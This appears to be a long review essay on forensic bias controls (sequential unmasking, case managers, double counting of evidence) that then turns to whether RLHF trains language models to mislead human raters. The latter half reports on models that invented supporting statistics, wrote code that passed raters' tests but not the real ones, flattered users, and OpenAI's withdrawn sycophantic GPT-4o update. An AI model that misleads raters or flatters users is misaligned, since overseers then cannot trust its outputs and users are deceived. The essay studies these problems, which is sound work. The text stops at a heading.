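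Another option is for the examiner to label each part of the first reading by confidence, for example green for certain, yellow for low certainty and red for questionable. Revising a yellow or red judgment is then easy to justify, but the laboratory could forbid changes to green ones or require a review by a second examiner who does not know the result. If much of the first reading is yellow or red, several examiners can interpret the evidence independently and agree on a reading before any of them sees the suspect's sample.

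Confidence labels are only useful if examiners choose them honestly. Biedermann and Gittelson, in *Commentary on "Strategic choice in linear sequential unmasking"* (2019), discuss a model by Roger Koppl, another signatory of the 2008 letter. In the model, an examiner picks a label by considering how likely later information is to overturn the judgment. Koppl concludes that whether the labels improve on the 2008 procedure depends on how the laboratory treats errors. For instance, if a laboratory punishes reversals of confident judgments, its examiners might label everything red, and the labels would no longer restrict anything.

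Biedermann and Gittelson reply that the right standard is whether the judgment was true, not whether it survived. They favour a scoring rule that weather forecasters use. An examiner states a probability q that a feature is real, and the penalty is (1 − q)² if it is real and q² if it is not. For an examiner who actually believes the probability is p, the expected penalty is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

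The expected penalty is smallest when q = p, so examiners do best by reporting their actual confidence. An examiner who is 70% sure expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.25 for reporting 50% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. However, a laboratory can calculate the penalty only when it knows the truth, which it usually does in test cases but not in real ones.

### Ordering information by bias, objectivity and relevance

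Fingerprint and DNA examiners compare one sample with another, so it is clear which to look at first. A pathologist or a crime scene investigator often has no second sample. Dror and the psychologist Jeff Kukucka designed LSU-E for such work, and also to make experts more consistent where bias is not the problem. Under LSU-E, an examiner or laboratory decides in advance what information to use and in what order, according to three criteria:

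- biasing power, or how strongly the information might push someone towards a conclusion
- objectivity, or how little its meaning depends on who interprets it
- relevance, or how essential it is to the task

The examiner starts with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information. For example, Dror says a detective should watch camera footage before reading eyewitness testimony.

*A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) presents a worksheet for putting this into practice. The user writes down each piece of information and its source, rates it from 1 to 5 on each criterion, explains the ratings and notes how to limit any harm. Low scores are good, so users rate objectivity and relevance in reverse, as subjectivity and irrelevance. The paper includes suggested typical scores, based on published experiments,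 and uses the Mayfield case as a worked example. The table applies the typical scores to that case.

| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print from the crime scene | 1 | 3 (5 if very poor) | 1 | Analyse it first and record the result |
| Computer's ranked list of candidates | 4 | 4 | 3 | Have someone else run the search and shuffle the list, and reveal the ranks after a first decision |
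| Mayfield's own prints | 4 | 4 | 1 | Show them once the first record is complete |
| First examiner's conclusion | 4 | 3 | 5 | Keep it from the verifier |
| Mayfield's background | 4 | 4 | 5 | Keep it from all examiners |

Mayfield's prints and Mayfield's background have the same scores for biasing power and subjectivity. They differ only in irrelevance, which is why an examiner should see the prints late and never see the background. Quigley-McBride and colleagues suggest that laboratories might set cut-off scores above which examiners never see a piece of information, but they do not specify the values. A cut-off for irrelevance makes more sense than one for biasing power, where a cut-off of 3 would hide the suspect's print from the examiner who has to compare it.

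The worked example fits the real case imperfectly. Mayfield ranked fourth on the computer's list, so the ranking did not single him out, and shuffling the candidates would probably have changed little. According to the Inspector General, the first examiner did not know whose prints he was looking at when he made the match, although Quigley-McBride and colleagues state that the FBI's examiners knew Mayfield was on a watch list. The first entry is the most useful, provided that the laboratory also holds the examiner to the record.

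Quigley-McBride and colleagues give a biasing score of 2 instead of 4 to an "evidence line-up", in which the examiner compares the crime-scene sample with samples from several people, not just the suspect. Line-ups make examiners more cautious about declaring a match.

### Deciding what the examiner needs to know

In 2015 the National Commission on Forensic Science, a US federal advisory body, adopted the rule that forensic scientists "should rely solely on task-relevant information". It defined this as information that a competent examiner needs in order to draw a conclusion from the physical evidence by correctly applying an accepted method. Sikorski and Gebharter (2025), in *The Criminalist's Paradox as a Counterexample to the Principle of Total Evidence*, put the idea in terms of probability. Let E be the evidence, such as the marks in a fingerprint, and H the hypothesis that the suspect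 left it. A further piece of information I is irrelevant if it leaves both of these probabilities unchanged:

P(E | H, I) = P(E | H) and P(E | not H, I) = P(E | not H)

Under this test, a suspect's confession is irrelevant to a fingerprint examiner because it changes only the probability of H, but the surface the print came from is relevant.

Gardner, Kelley and colleagues (2019), in *What do forensic analysts consider relevant to their decision making?*, found little consensus among working examiners about which information is relevant. They therefore think each discipline must settle that question before it can properly control information.

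Anyone who decides that a confession is irrelevant has already heard about it, so the usual solution is to give that decision to a case manager rather than the examiner. As Thompson describes the role, a case manager knows the whole case, talks to the police, helps decide which items to test and how, and tells the examiner only the facts that bear on the test. A fingerprint examiner might learn what surface the print came from, and a bloodstain examiner might learn what weather the stain was exposed to. The case manager later explains the written results to the investigators.

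Using case managers also addresses the opposite problem of examiners who know too little. Thompson cites Keith Inman and Norah Rudin, who described laboratories that ran useless and even harmful tests because their analysts had misunderstood the case. Inman and Rudin once concluded that forensic scientists should know as much about a case as possible, but both later signed the 2008 letter. Thompson also collected analysts' notes that show how involved some of them were. One DNA analyst in Virginia wrote of a suspect, "Need this case to put S. away". Krane and colleagues warn, however, that case managers may leak information by accident.

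When the first examiner cannot avoid the context, for example because they also worked at the crime scene, a laboratory can use blind re-examination. *Developing Effective Methods for Addressing Contextual Bias in Forensic Science* (2018) defines this as having a second examiner repeat the first examiner's key judgments without having seen the potentially biasing information. Blind verification only requires that the second examiner does not know the first examiner's conclusion, so a verifier who has heard about a confession could still repeat an error that the confession caused.

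### The criminalist's paradox

When a confession influences an examiner's conclusion, a jury that also hears about the confession counts it twice. Thompson calls this the criminalist's paradox, because the examiner may be right more often but still mislead the court.

The argument relies on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of finding a piece of evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds of the claim by this ratio gives the new odds. The odds can be multiplied by the ratios for two pieces of evidence in turn if the only connection between the two pieces is that each depends on whether the claim is true.

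Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds that the suspect left a particular print are 1 to 10 before any evidence comes in. The suspect's confession has a likelihood ratio of 10, and the similarity of the prints has one of 5.

| What goes into the calculation | Combined ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print only | 5 | 5 to 10 | 33% |
| Print and confession, counted once each | 50 | 50 to 10 | 83% |
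| Print once and confession twice | 500 | 500 to 10 | 98% |

An examiner who looks only at the print should think a match is unlikely, while one who also considers the confession should think it likely and will be right in five out of six such cases. But if the second examiner reports a ratio of 50 for the print itself, the court, which has heard about the confession separately, will multiply that by the confession's ratio of 10 to get 500. It will then believe that the chance of a mistake is about 1 in 50, when it is really 1 in 6.

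Thompson's own figures are about the false positive rate, which is how often an examiner declares a match between prints from different people. The value of a match as evidence is roughly one divided by this rate, as long as the examiner recognises nearly all true matches. If hearing about a confession raises the rate from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, the match loses half its value, and if it raises the rate to 1 in 1,000, the match loses 90%.

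The court also loses a chance to discover that the other evidence is wrong. Thompson gives the example of Josiah Sutton, a Texan convicted of rape. The victim had identified him, and a DNA analyst had reported that a mixed sample might contain his DNA. Later testing ruled him out. The analyst had known about the identification before running the test, and the victim knew about the DNA result when she testified. The jury heard what seemed to be two independent pieces of evidence, but each had probably strengthened the other.

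Some researchers still think examiners should use context. Curley, Munro and Lages argued in 2020 that context can make experienced examiners more reliable, and cited an experiment in which knowing DNA results sometimes improved fingerprint comparisons. According to Sikorski and Gebharter, Kukucka replied that someone with no training could also score well by copying the DNA result, but that it would be absurd to treat that person's opinion as independent evidence.

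Thompson compares the examiner's role with roles in medicine, arguing that the doctor who makes the final diagnosis should know everything about the patient but the specialist who reads one scan should not. He cites a study of heart ultrasound scans in which knowing the patient's history and symptoms greatly increased the readers' false positive rate. Sikorski and Gebharter extend this into an objection to the principle of total evidence, a widely accepted rule in philosophy that people should base conclusions on all the relevant evidence they have. They argue that a judge should follow the rule, but that someone applying a defined procedure, such as fingerprint analysis, should use only the evidence the procedure is designed to use.

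Disclosure could also, in principle, prevent double counting. If the examiner said that the figure of 50 already included the confession, the court could avoid multiplying by 10 again. But fingerprint examiners typically report only a match, a non-match or an inconclusive result, so a court can't work out how much the confession contributed to a reported match. Examiners may not know how much it influenced them. Sikorski and Gebharter note that nobody has tested how irrelevant information in forensic work affects real verdicts, and that such a study may be impossible because the correct verdict is so hard to establish. They cite a 2022 simulation that found a harmful effect.

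### What laboratories have adopted, and whether it works

Thompson wrote in 2011 that few laboratories used case managers or sequential unmasking, and that blind testing was rare in the ones he knew. Quigley-McBride and colleagues reported in 2022 that a growing number of laboratories were using linear sequential unmasking, but that few had published accounts of how they did it. The accounts they list come from work on firearms, bloodstains and insects found with bodies. Dror notes that the FBI's linear procedure was at least partly a response to the Mayfield report.

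The fact that laboratories have adopted sequential unmasking does not show that it reduces errors. As soon as the 2008 letter appeared, the biologist Jeffrey Wells objected that nobody knew how often DNA analysts were biased, so laboratories that followed the advice would not know whether it had helped. Krane and colleagues agreed that more research was needed, but thought it foolish to assume that DNA analysts were immune to a bias found in so many other settings.

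Brent Ostrum, another critic, then checked the studies that Krane and colleagues had cited. Several had tested only students, and one with 180 mental health experts had found no statistically significant bias. The two fingerprint studies from 2006 had mostly pushed experts away from declaring a match, whereas bias in favor of the prosecution would push them toward one. Krane and colleagues had a reasonable case for caution, because blind procedures are standard in most sciences. But evidence that examiners are biased, however strong, would not show that changing the order in which they receive information removes the bias.

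Few studies have directly tested whether changing the order of information protects against bias, and one of them had a discouraging result. In *Bias is persistent*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2024) tested this with people estimating how likely an offender was to commit another crime. They gave 308 laypeople some background instruction and a fictional case, which the participants scored with a standard risk assessment tool before making an overall judgment. One group saw only the information that the tool required. A second group also saw irrelevant information before using the tool, and a third saw it afterwards. The irrelevant information biased people's judgments equally whether it came before or after the tool.

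Kukucka and Quigley-McBride objected that LSU-E would have excluded the irrelevant information. They also pointed out that the researchers had told all participants the correct score from the tool, which does not happen in practice. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) defended both decisions in their reply, *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*. They argued that forensic psychologists have little guidance on what is relevant and often use irrelevant information anyway, and that giving everyone the correct score ensured that all participants started from the same point. They accepted that future studies should test experts and include other parts of LSU-E, such as documenting each change of mind.

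The second objection is more serious. Sequential unmasking is supposed to protect the first judgment, but the experiment replaced that judgment with the correct score before participants gave their final answer. It therefore could not show whether the order of information had made the first judgment more accurate. It did show that having the correct score in front of them did not protect participants' final judgments from irrelevant information. A laboratory that reveals such information late should probably keep the first judgment and give it weight. Anyone adapting the procedure for human raters of AI would also have to choose whether to use the first or the final judgment.

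### Lost information, blinding and cost

The most practical objection is that an examiner who learns something late may do the wrong examination. Freeman and Strömmer (2021), in *Letter to the Editor re: Dror and Kukucka*, cite the case of George Floyd, who died after a Minneapolis police officer knelt on his neck for nine minutes. To avoid bias, the pathologist chose not to watch the video of the killing before the autopsy. The autopsy found fentanyl, some heart disease and no obvious injury to the airway. Freeman and Strömmer argue that the circumstances of a sudden death in custody are a pivotal starting point for the investigation, and that investigators should never hide or ignore them. They add that Dror and Kukucka also recognised that unmasking some information in sequence could impede this kind of investigation.

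This conflicts with the usual advice. In its account of LSU-E, *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (2024) recommends that a pathologist examine the body first because it is objective, relevant and minimally biasing.

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing LSU with blinding. Blinding withholds information entirely, as when a researcher in a drug trial never learns which patients received the drug. Dror and colleagues stress that sequential unmasking only delays relevant information until the examiner needs it. The examiner may then revise the first judgment within limits. A pathologist following LSU-E would therefore still watch the video before deciding how Floyd had died.

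This reply works well for a fingerprint, which an examiner can look at again, but less well for an autopsy. A pathologist who does not know about the pressure on the neck may fail to check or preserve evidence that is later lost. Following the 2008 letter's advice that the case manager choose the tests, a case manager could watch the video and request a detailed examination of the neck. This would get the right tests done, but the request would hint at the cause of death.

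Freeman and Strömmer propose an additional safeguard, in which the investigator imagines the same events with different people, such as a large Black man kneeling on the neck of a slight white woman who has a prescription for fentanyl. If the conclusion about the cause of death would change, the identities of those involved are influencing it. In Floyd's case, they say, the pathologist should have disregarded the officer's job, Floyd's race and size, and the fact that the fentanyl was illegal, but not the restraint. The exercise helps to identify which facts are causing bias, but it depends on people imagining their own reactions accurately. Thompson cites decades of research suggesting that people are bad at explaining their own judgments.

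Supporters of sequential unmasking think it adds only modestly to the work of an examination. Thompson argues that the DNA version takes relatively little extra effort and does not need a second person. Dror and colleagues expect confidence labels to require only "a bit more specification", and Quigley-McBride and colleagues believe that examiners could use their worksheet after a short training session. These are the designers' estimates rather than measurements of staff time. Case managers and blind re-examination clearly take more staff time because they require a second qualified person.

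Sequential unmasking may offset some of that cost by making a laboratory's experts more credible in court. Thompson and Scurich (2019), in *How Cross-Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors' Evaluations of Forensic Science*, found that jurors thought an expert less credible, and were less likely to convict, when the expert admitted relying on subjective judgment and seeing irrelevant information. Their results suggest that experts can protect themselves from this challenge by adopting procedures that keep such information from them. Jurors might therefore give more weight to an expert who follows such a procedure, even if no one has yet established how many errors it prevents.

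## Whether training on human ratings teaches models to mislead raters

Unlike a fingerprint, a model trained on human ratings changes in response to the people who judge it. If raters approve of a certain kind of wrong answer, training can make the model produce more such answers. This worry combines three claims that need separate evidence: that answers can fool raters, that training rewards answers for fooling them, and that training has made models better at it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models trained with RLHF sometimes pander to users or give answers that are hard to check. The best-known experiment on whether models learn to fool raters appeared in 2024, and a later re-examination found serious faults in it.

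### The experiment on readers and programmers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether misleading answers arise when nobody intends them. In most earlier studies, researchers had told models to deceive people, or trained them on examples or rewards designed to produce bad behaviour. Wen and colleagues trained two small language models with RLHF and compared how well people judged their answers before and after the training.

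The reading task used passages of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Each came with a question and two answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model picked an answer and argued for it. Raters saw the passage and the model's argument and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem, and raters had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it on their own test cases. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the dataset's tests for its problem, an average of 34.

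These raters were probably harder to fool than most. The 35 readers were mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and the researchers had dismissed ten others, particularly those who blindly agreed with the model. The ten programmers were students experienced in Python. A correct verdict on a reading question earned $3 instead of $1.50, and a confident correct verdict on a program earned $9. Raters did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

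The researchers tried three rewards. For the reading task, one reward model imitated people's judgments of similar arguments in an earlier experiment on debate, and another imitated votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For the programming task, they had too few human ratings to fit a reward model, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. They chose this rule because raters in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. The correlation between the rule's results and raters' judgments was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between different raters' judgments.

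| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' verdicts that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

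Raters approved more answers after training, although accuracy rarely improved. With the Chatbot Arena reward, accuracy fell by 1.8 points. The last column of the table gives the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters accept. According to the paper's summary, this rate rose by 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming. These are percentage points, and the relative increases are 59% and 62%. The comparison covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong cannot explain the increase.

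Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so the raters did not become careless. Error rates rose for more than 70% of readers and 90% of programmers, so the result was not caused by a few gullible people. But the increase among the programmers barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.049), as there were only ten of them.

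Before training, the reading model often contradicted itself, for example by defending one answer at the start and the other at the end. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more convincing. One rater accepted a wrong answer about academic publishing because of the "statistics in the article", which the model had made up. The trained programming model wrote denser code with fewer helper functions. Raters struggled to follow the code and relied on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 27% of the dataset's tests. The original model's program passed 58% of the dataset's tests, but its clearer structure made the error easy to find.

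Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. Accuracy improved, and false positives rose much less. On the reading task, the explanations were generally unconvincing, so raters said they were unsure. The flawed reward, more than reinforcement learning itself, therefore seems to have taught the models to mislead.

### The bugs and the partial rerun

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on the experiment. When they repeated the training for the reading task, their models gave the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of questions. The original team's published starting model also chose B 88.5% of the time. These results made them suspicious, so they checked the code.

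They found that the software had cut the passages to fit a limit of 482 tokens, about a tenth of their average length, before giving them to the model being trained. GPT-4o, a much stronger model, judged that for 88.6% of the training questions, the shortened passage did not contain enough information to answer the question. The model being trained usually could not work out the answer, so the best it could do was guess and argue well for the guess.

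The reward model had no access to the passage, so it could not tell a real quotation from an invented one and could only score how plausible an argument sounded. People in the debate experiment that supplied the human judgments had not read the whole passage either, but they had other help, including a tool that marked which quotations came from the text.

The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The software cut off the end of roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this limit may have encouraged dense code, which would explain why the programs became harder to read even if the model had not learned to mislead.

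They corrected and reran only one of the three setups, the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward. Using the original code, they first reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then made three changes:

- they gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model
- they replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a newer model that can read longer texts
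- they had the model reason before it answered, and rewrote the reward model's instructions

With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at around 50%.

A further run kept the new model and instructions but again withheld most of the text. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which confirms that access to the passage matters a great deal. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the newer model or the new instructions were enough to remove it. This undercuts the claim by Chandna and colleagues that the missing text entirely explains the pattern. They could not afford the runs needed to find out which change removed it. Either way, the original result depends on details that another developer might easily change.

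The rerun also had no human raters. Wen and colleagues' main finding was that people accepted more of the model's wrong answers. Nobody has measured this for the corrected model, which was still wrong 28% of the time. Its remaining errors may be more convincing than before, less so or about the same.

Higher accuracy would limit the harm even if raters accepted most wrong answers. If they accepted 70% of the corrected model's wrong answers, as they did after training in the original experiment, about 20% of all its answers would be both wrong and accepted. A similar rough calculation for the original experiment gives 22% before training and 35% after it. Raters could therefore accept a larger share of a model's wrong answers after training but be misled less often overall.

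### What the dispute leaves standing

Chandna and colleagues report that the original team considers the missing information part of the design. The team said it wanted to imitate flawed supervision, and that a person with only a few minutes cannot check a long article either. In a longer reply, the team added that it had never told the models to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded deception, and that popular training software often cuts long inputs short. It still described the effect as unintended, but accepted that intention is a matter of degree.

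This is a reasonable defence of giving the reward model limited information, though perhaps not of hiding the passage completely, since the raters in the study at least had the text in front of them. It is a much weaker defence of hiding most of the passage from the model being trained. Even when raters are rushed, a developer would normally want the model to read the material, because otherwise it cannot learn to answer correctly. Chandna and colleagues also complain that the paper never mentions these restrictions. A table in its appendix does list the reward model's inputs without the passage, but a reader could easily take that for shorthand, and the main text does not discuss the omission.

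Chandna and colleagues agree that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They consider this clear in theory, and they say deployed systems trained on user feedback have already misled people. But they think the effects reported for ordinary RLHF with hired raters are probably much too large.

Wen and colleagues' measurements of human error still hold for the models they trained. Even before RLHF, raters accepted 30 to 47% of wrong answers, which is good evidence that wrong answers can fool raters who have the source material and a financial reason to be careful. Raters accepted more wrong answers after training. But the 24-point increase is a poor estimate of what RLHF does in general, because in this experiment the reward could not detect which answers were correct and the model usually could not find the correct one.

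The programming result holds up better against the criticism. Its reward came from running the programs, the cuts affected a minority of problems, and the critics said they would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of the effect. But this result comes from only ten raters. The obvious next step would be to rerun both tasks with the bugs fixed and new human raters.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides further evidence that RLHF can make models less truthful. It reports that two Llama models became more indifferent to the truth after RLHF. This does not settle the dispute, because a model can become more indifferent to the truth without becoming better at fooling raters.

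### Ratings that favour agreement

Sycophancy is easier to trace to human ratings because researchers can look for it in the ratings. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of ratings from the AI company Anthropic. GPT-4 described each pair of answers using 23 features, such as whether an answer was truthful or matched the user's beliefs, and the researchers then estimated how each feature affected the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters chose. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

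They then tested human raters and the reward model used to train Anthropic's chatbot Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. A user stated each misconception, and one answer convincingly agreed while another corrected it. The reward model scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also tended to prefer explained corrections, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The raters could not look anything up and, unlike the imagined users, did not hold the misconceptions.

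This test was deliberately severe. For each misconception, the researchers generated 4,096 sycophantic answers and used a reward model to choose the best one. The test shows that both people and reward models can prefer well-written falsehoods to the truth, but not how often raters would see such answers in ordinary work.

A more recent study from Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), suggests that raters' general preference for agreement is weak. The researchers note that agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy, so they used an AI grader to judge both whether users' claims were valid and how far each answer agreed with them. In a check on 299 examples, the grader's verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched those of most human reviewers 92% of the time. The researchers then applied the grader to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena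 and Community Alignment (which has raters from five countries). The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable answer won than lost.

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Raters' preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple account that raters teach models to flatter. The 23-point gap in Chatbot Arena is an important exception. Users there clearly favoured answers that went along with mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, while raters in Community Alignment slightly favoured answers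 that did not.

One possible reason is that Chatbot Arena's users judge answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such ratings make models more sycophantic, because a rater who shares the mistake in the question tends to prefer an answer that repeats it. The Chatbot Arena figure fits this conjecture but doesn't confirm it, since the datasets also differ in their instructions, topics and raters.

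Even a weak preference among raters can matter once training amplifies it. Excluding ties, raters preferred the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Much of this came from cases where agreement was justified, but, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest, a reward model may learn to favor agreement in general.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether selecting answers by a reward model's score amplifies the reward model's bias. They generated several answers to each question and kept the one that scored highest. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common where the reward model favoured agreeing with a user's mistake, and less common where it favoured correcting the mistake. They also found that a model trained with RLHF was more sycophantic than the version it started from. These results support the claim that training on a biased reward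 strengthens the behaviour the reward favours, although agreeing with a user is only one way to win a rater's approval.

The results for Claude 2 were less consistent. Sharma and colleagues found that some forms of sycophancy increased during its reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so earlier training probably contributed. When they used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, two of the three forms they measured became less common. A reward model that is sometimes sycophantic may still be less so than the model it is training.

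### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The clearest case in a widely used product is an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

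The update had added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI statement from the days after the withdrawal, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's account is an early explanation of its own mistake and did not come from a controlled experiment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI has not published a test that isolates the effect of the new reward. The feedback came from users, whose interests differ from those of hired raters. A user may give a flattering reply a thumbs-up because they enjoy it, without being fooled about any fact. The episode is therefore fairly good evidence that rewarding approval can make a model more sycophantic,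 but only weak evidence that it makes a model better at passing off wrong answers as right.

The incident also shows how the same weakness can affect both training and testing. Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its automated tests also looked good, but it had no test specifically for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would be willing to block future releases over testers' concerns, even when users' ratings were good.

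## Raters who see the model's answer before they check it

The people who tried OpenAI's update before its release had little reason to check what it told them. By contrast, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, paid 106 people to check a model's answers and gave them a search engine and twenty minutes. On average, their research made them more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong.

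### Twenty minutes of research

The participants were freelancers in Britain hired through the website Upwork. Over several weeks, each worked through 48 questions, with two possible answers each, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. One question asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The researchers had reworded the law and surgery questions so that nobody could find them by searching for the exact text, and experts had confirmed the answers.

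For each question, participants used a slider to say how likely each answer was, at three points:

1. after reading the question, before any help
2. after reading an answer and explanation from GPT-4
3. after about 20 minutes of online research, in which they could not use AI

GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, but participants knew only that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of the participants also received a list of points GPT-4 suggested they look into.

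The list did not help. People who had it answered 73% of the questions correctly and people without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. Each participant spent about 16 hours on research, at 20 minutes a question, and did no better than they would have by agreeing with GPT-4 every time, which would have scored 75%.

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer when they read it, and more confident again after their research, whether the answer was right or wrong. The overall shift towards GPT-4 was smaller when it was wrong, so participants had some ability to tell the difference. According to the extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), confidence in wrong answers still rose in the second wave of participants, even though they could earn a $15 bonus for a correct answer on top of $17.50 per question. The researchers had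 not planned this analysis in advance, and it relies on only 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong.

### How finding nothing came to count as support

Participants also explained their reasoning in a few sentences. These three examples come from questions that GPT-4 got wrong. One participant, on a question about hearsay, decided that the evidence met several exceptions to the rule and saw no argument for the other option. Another researched a medical condition, found nothing that contradicted GPT-4 and wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." A third said their research hadn't settled the question and leaned towards the AI because they thought it was usually right.

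A search that turns up no contradiction is evidence for an answer, but its strength depends on how likely the search was to expose a mistake. Let c be the chance that research exposes a wrong answer, and suppose that it never casts doubt on a right one. After a search that finds nothing:

odds that the answer is right = earlier odds / (1 − c)

If a model is right 75% of the time, the odds that its answer is right are 3 to 1 before the rater searches for errors. Let c be the chance that a search exposes an error when the answer is wrong. If c is 80%, a search that finds no error raises the odds to 15 to 1, or a 94% chance that the answer is right. If c is 20%, the odds rise only to 3.75 to 1, or 79%. The participants were probably closer to the second case. Experts who looked at the questions GPT-4 had got wrong thought that only 39% of its research suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert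 towards the right answer.

Some increase in confidence was therefore reasonable. But a rater who knew how weak the search was would lose confidence in wrong answers on average. With c at 20%, confidence falls to zero for a fifth of the wrong answers and rises to 79% for the rest, averaging 63%, down from 75%. The participants' average rose instead, so they probably overrated their own searches. Alternatively, they may have underestimated GPT-4's accuracy when they first read its answer and corrected their estimate later, since nobody had told them exactly how accurate it was.

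The instructions may have made things worse. In the first wave, anyone who finished early had to spend the remaining time verifying specific claims in GPT-4's answer. A wrong legal argument can contain many true statements, and a rater who confirms them one by one may become more confident in its conclusion. Recchia and colleagues suspect that this happened to participants whenever they found support for any of the model's claims. This resembles the circular reasoning of the FBI's fingerprint examiner in the Mayfield case.

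### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

Bowman and colleagues reported a more encouraging result from an earlier experiment in 2022. People who could question a language model answered more questions correctly than either the model or people working alone. The researchers suggested that tactics such as cross-examining the model had helped.

Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts and found instead that longer conversations went with worse results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge. People who ended up with the right answer had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for people who ended up with the wrong one. Accuracy was highest when people had sent no messages. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model.

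This suggests that people answered the questions they knew and otherwise accepted the model's answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone knows the answers to 30% of a set of four-option questions, and the model gets 70% right whether or not the person knows the answer. The person would score about 48% alone by guessing the rest. If they deferred to the model on the rest instead, they would score 30% plus 70% of the remaining 70%, or 79%, and beat the model without finding a flaw in its reasoning. This advantage disappears once the model knows everything the person knows.

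The transcripts can't prove that people used this strategy. Hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, which would produce the same pattern even if cross-examination helped. In the experiment's other test, people had only five minutes to read long stories, and conversation length showed no relationship to accuracy. Few people could have known those answers in advance, so the strategy would have been little use.

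Before their main study, Recchia and colleagues ran an experiment with 192 people and questions that few of them could answer unaided. Participants chatted with GPT-3.5, which was right on three of each person's four questions. Those who only chatted with it scored 69%, significantly worse than the model's 75%. Those who first read the model's arguments for both possible answers scored 73%. According to the extended version, the chat multiplied the odds people gave the model's answer by about five in the first group and three in the second. The second group was also more accurate when the model was wrong, though this was another unplanned analysis.

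The transcripts from this experiment give some idea of how people catch a model's errors. In 72 conversations, the participant reached the right answer even though the model had been wrong when the researchers asked it beforehand. In 20 of them, the model gave the right answer this time. In 40, the participant drew out contradictions, pieced the answer together from several replies, or did both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that was consistently wrong or could lie competently.

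### What a first impression can protect

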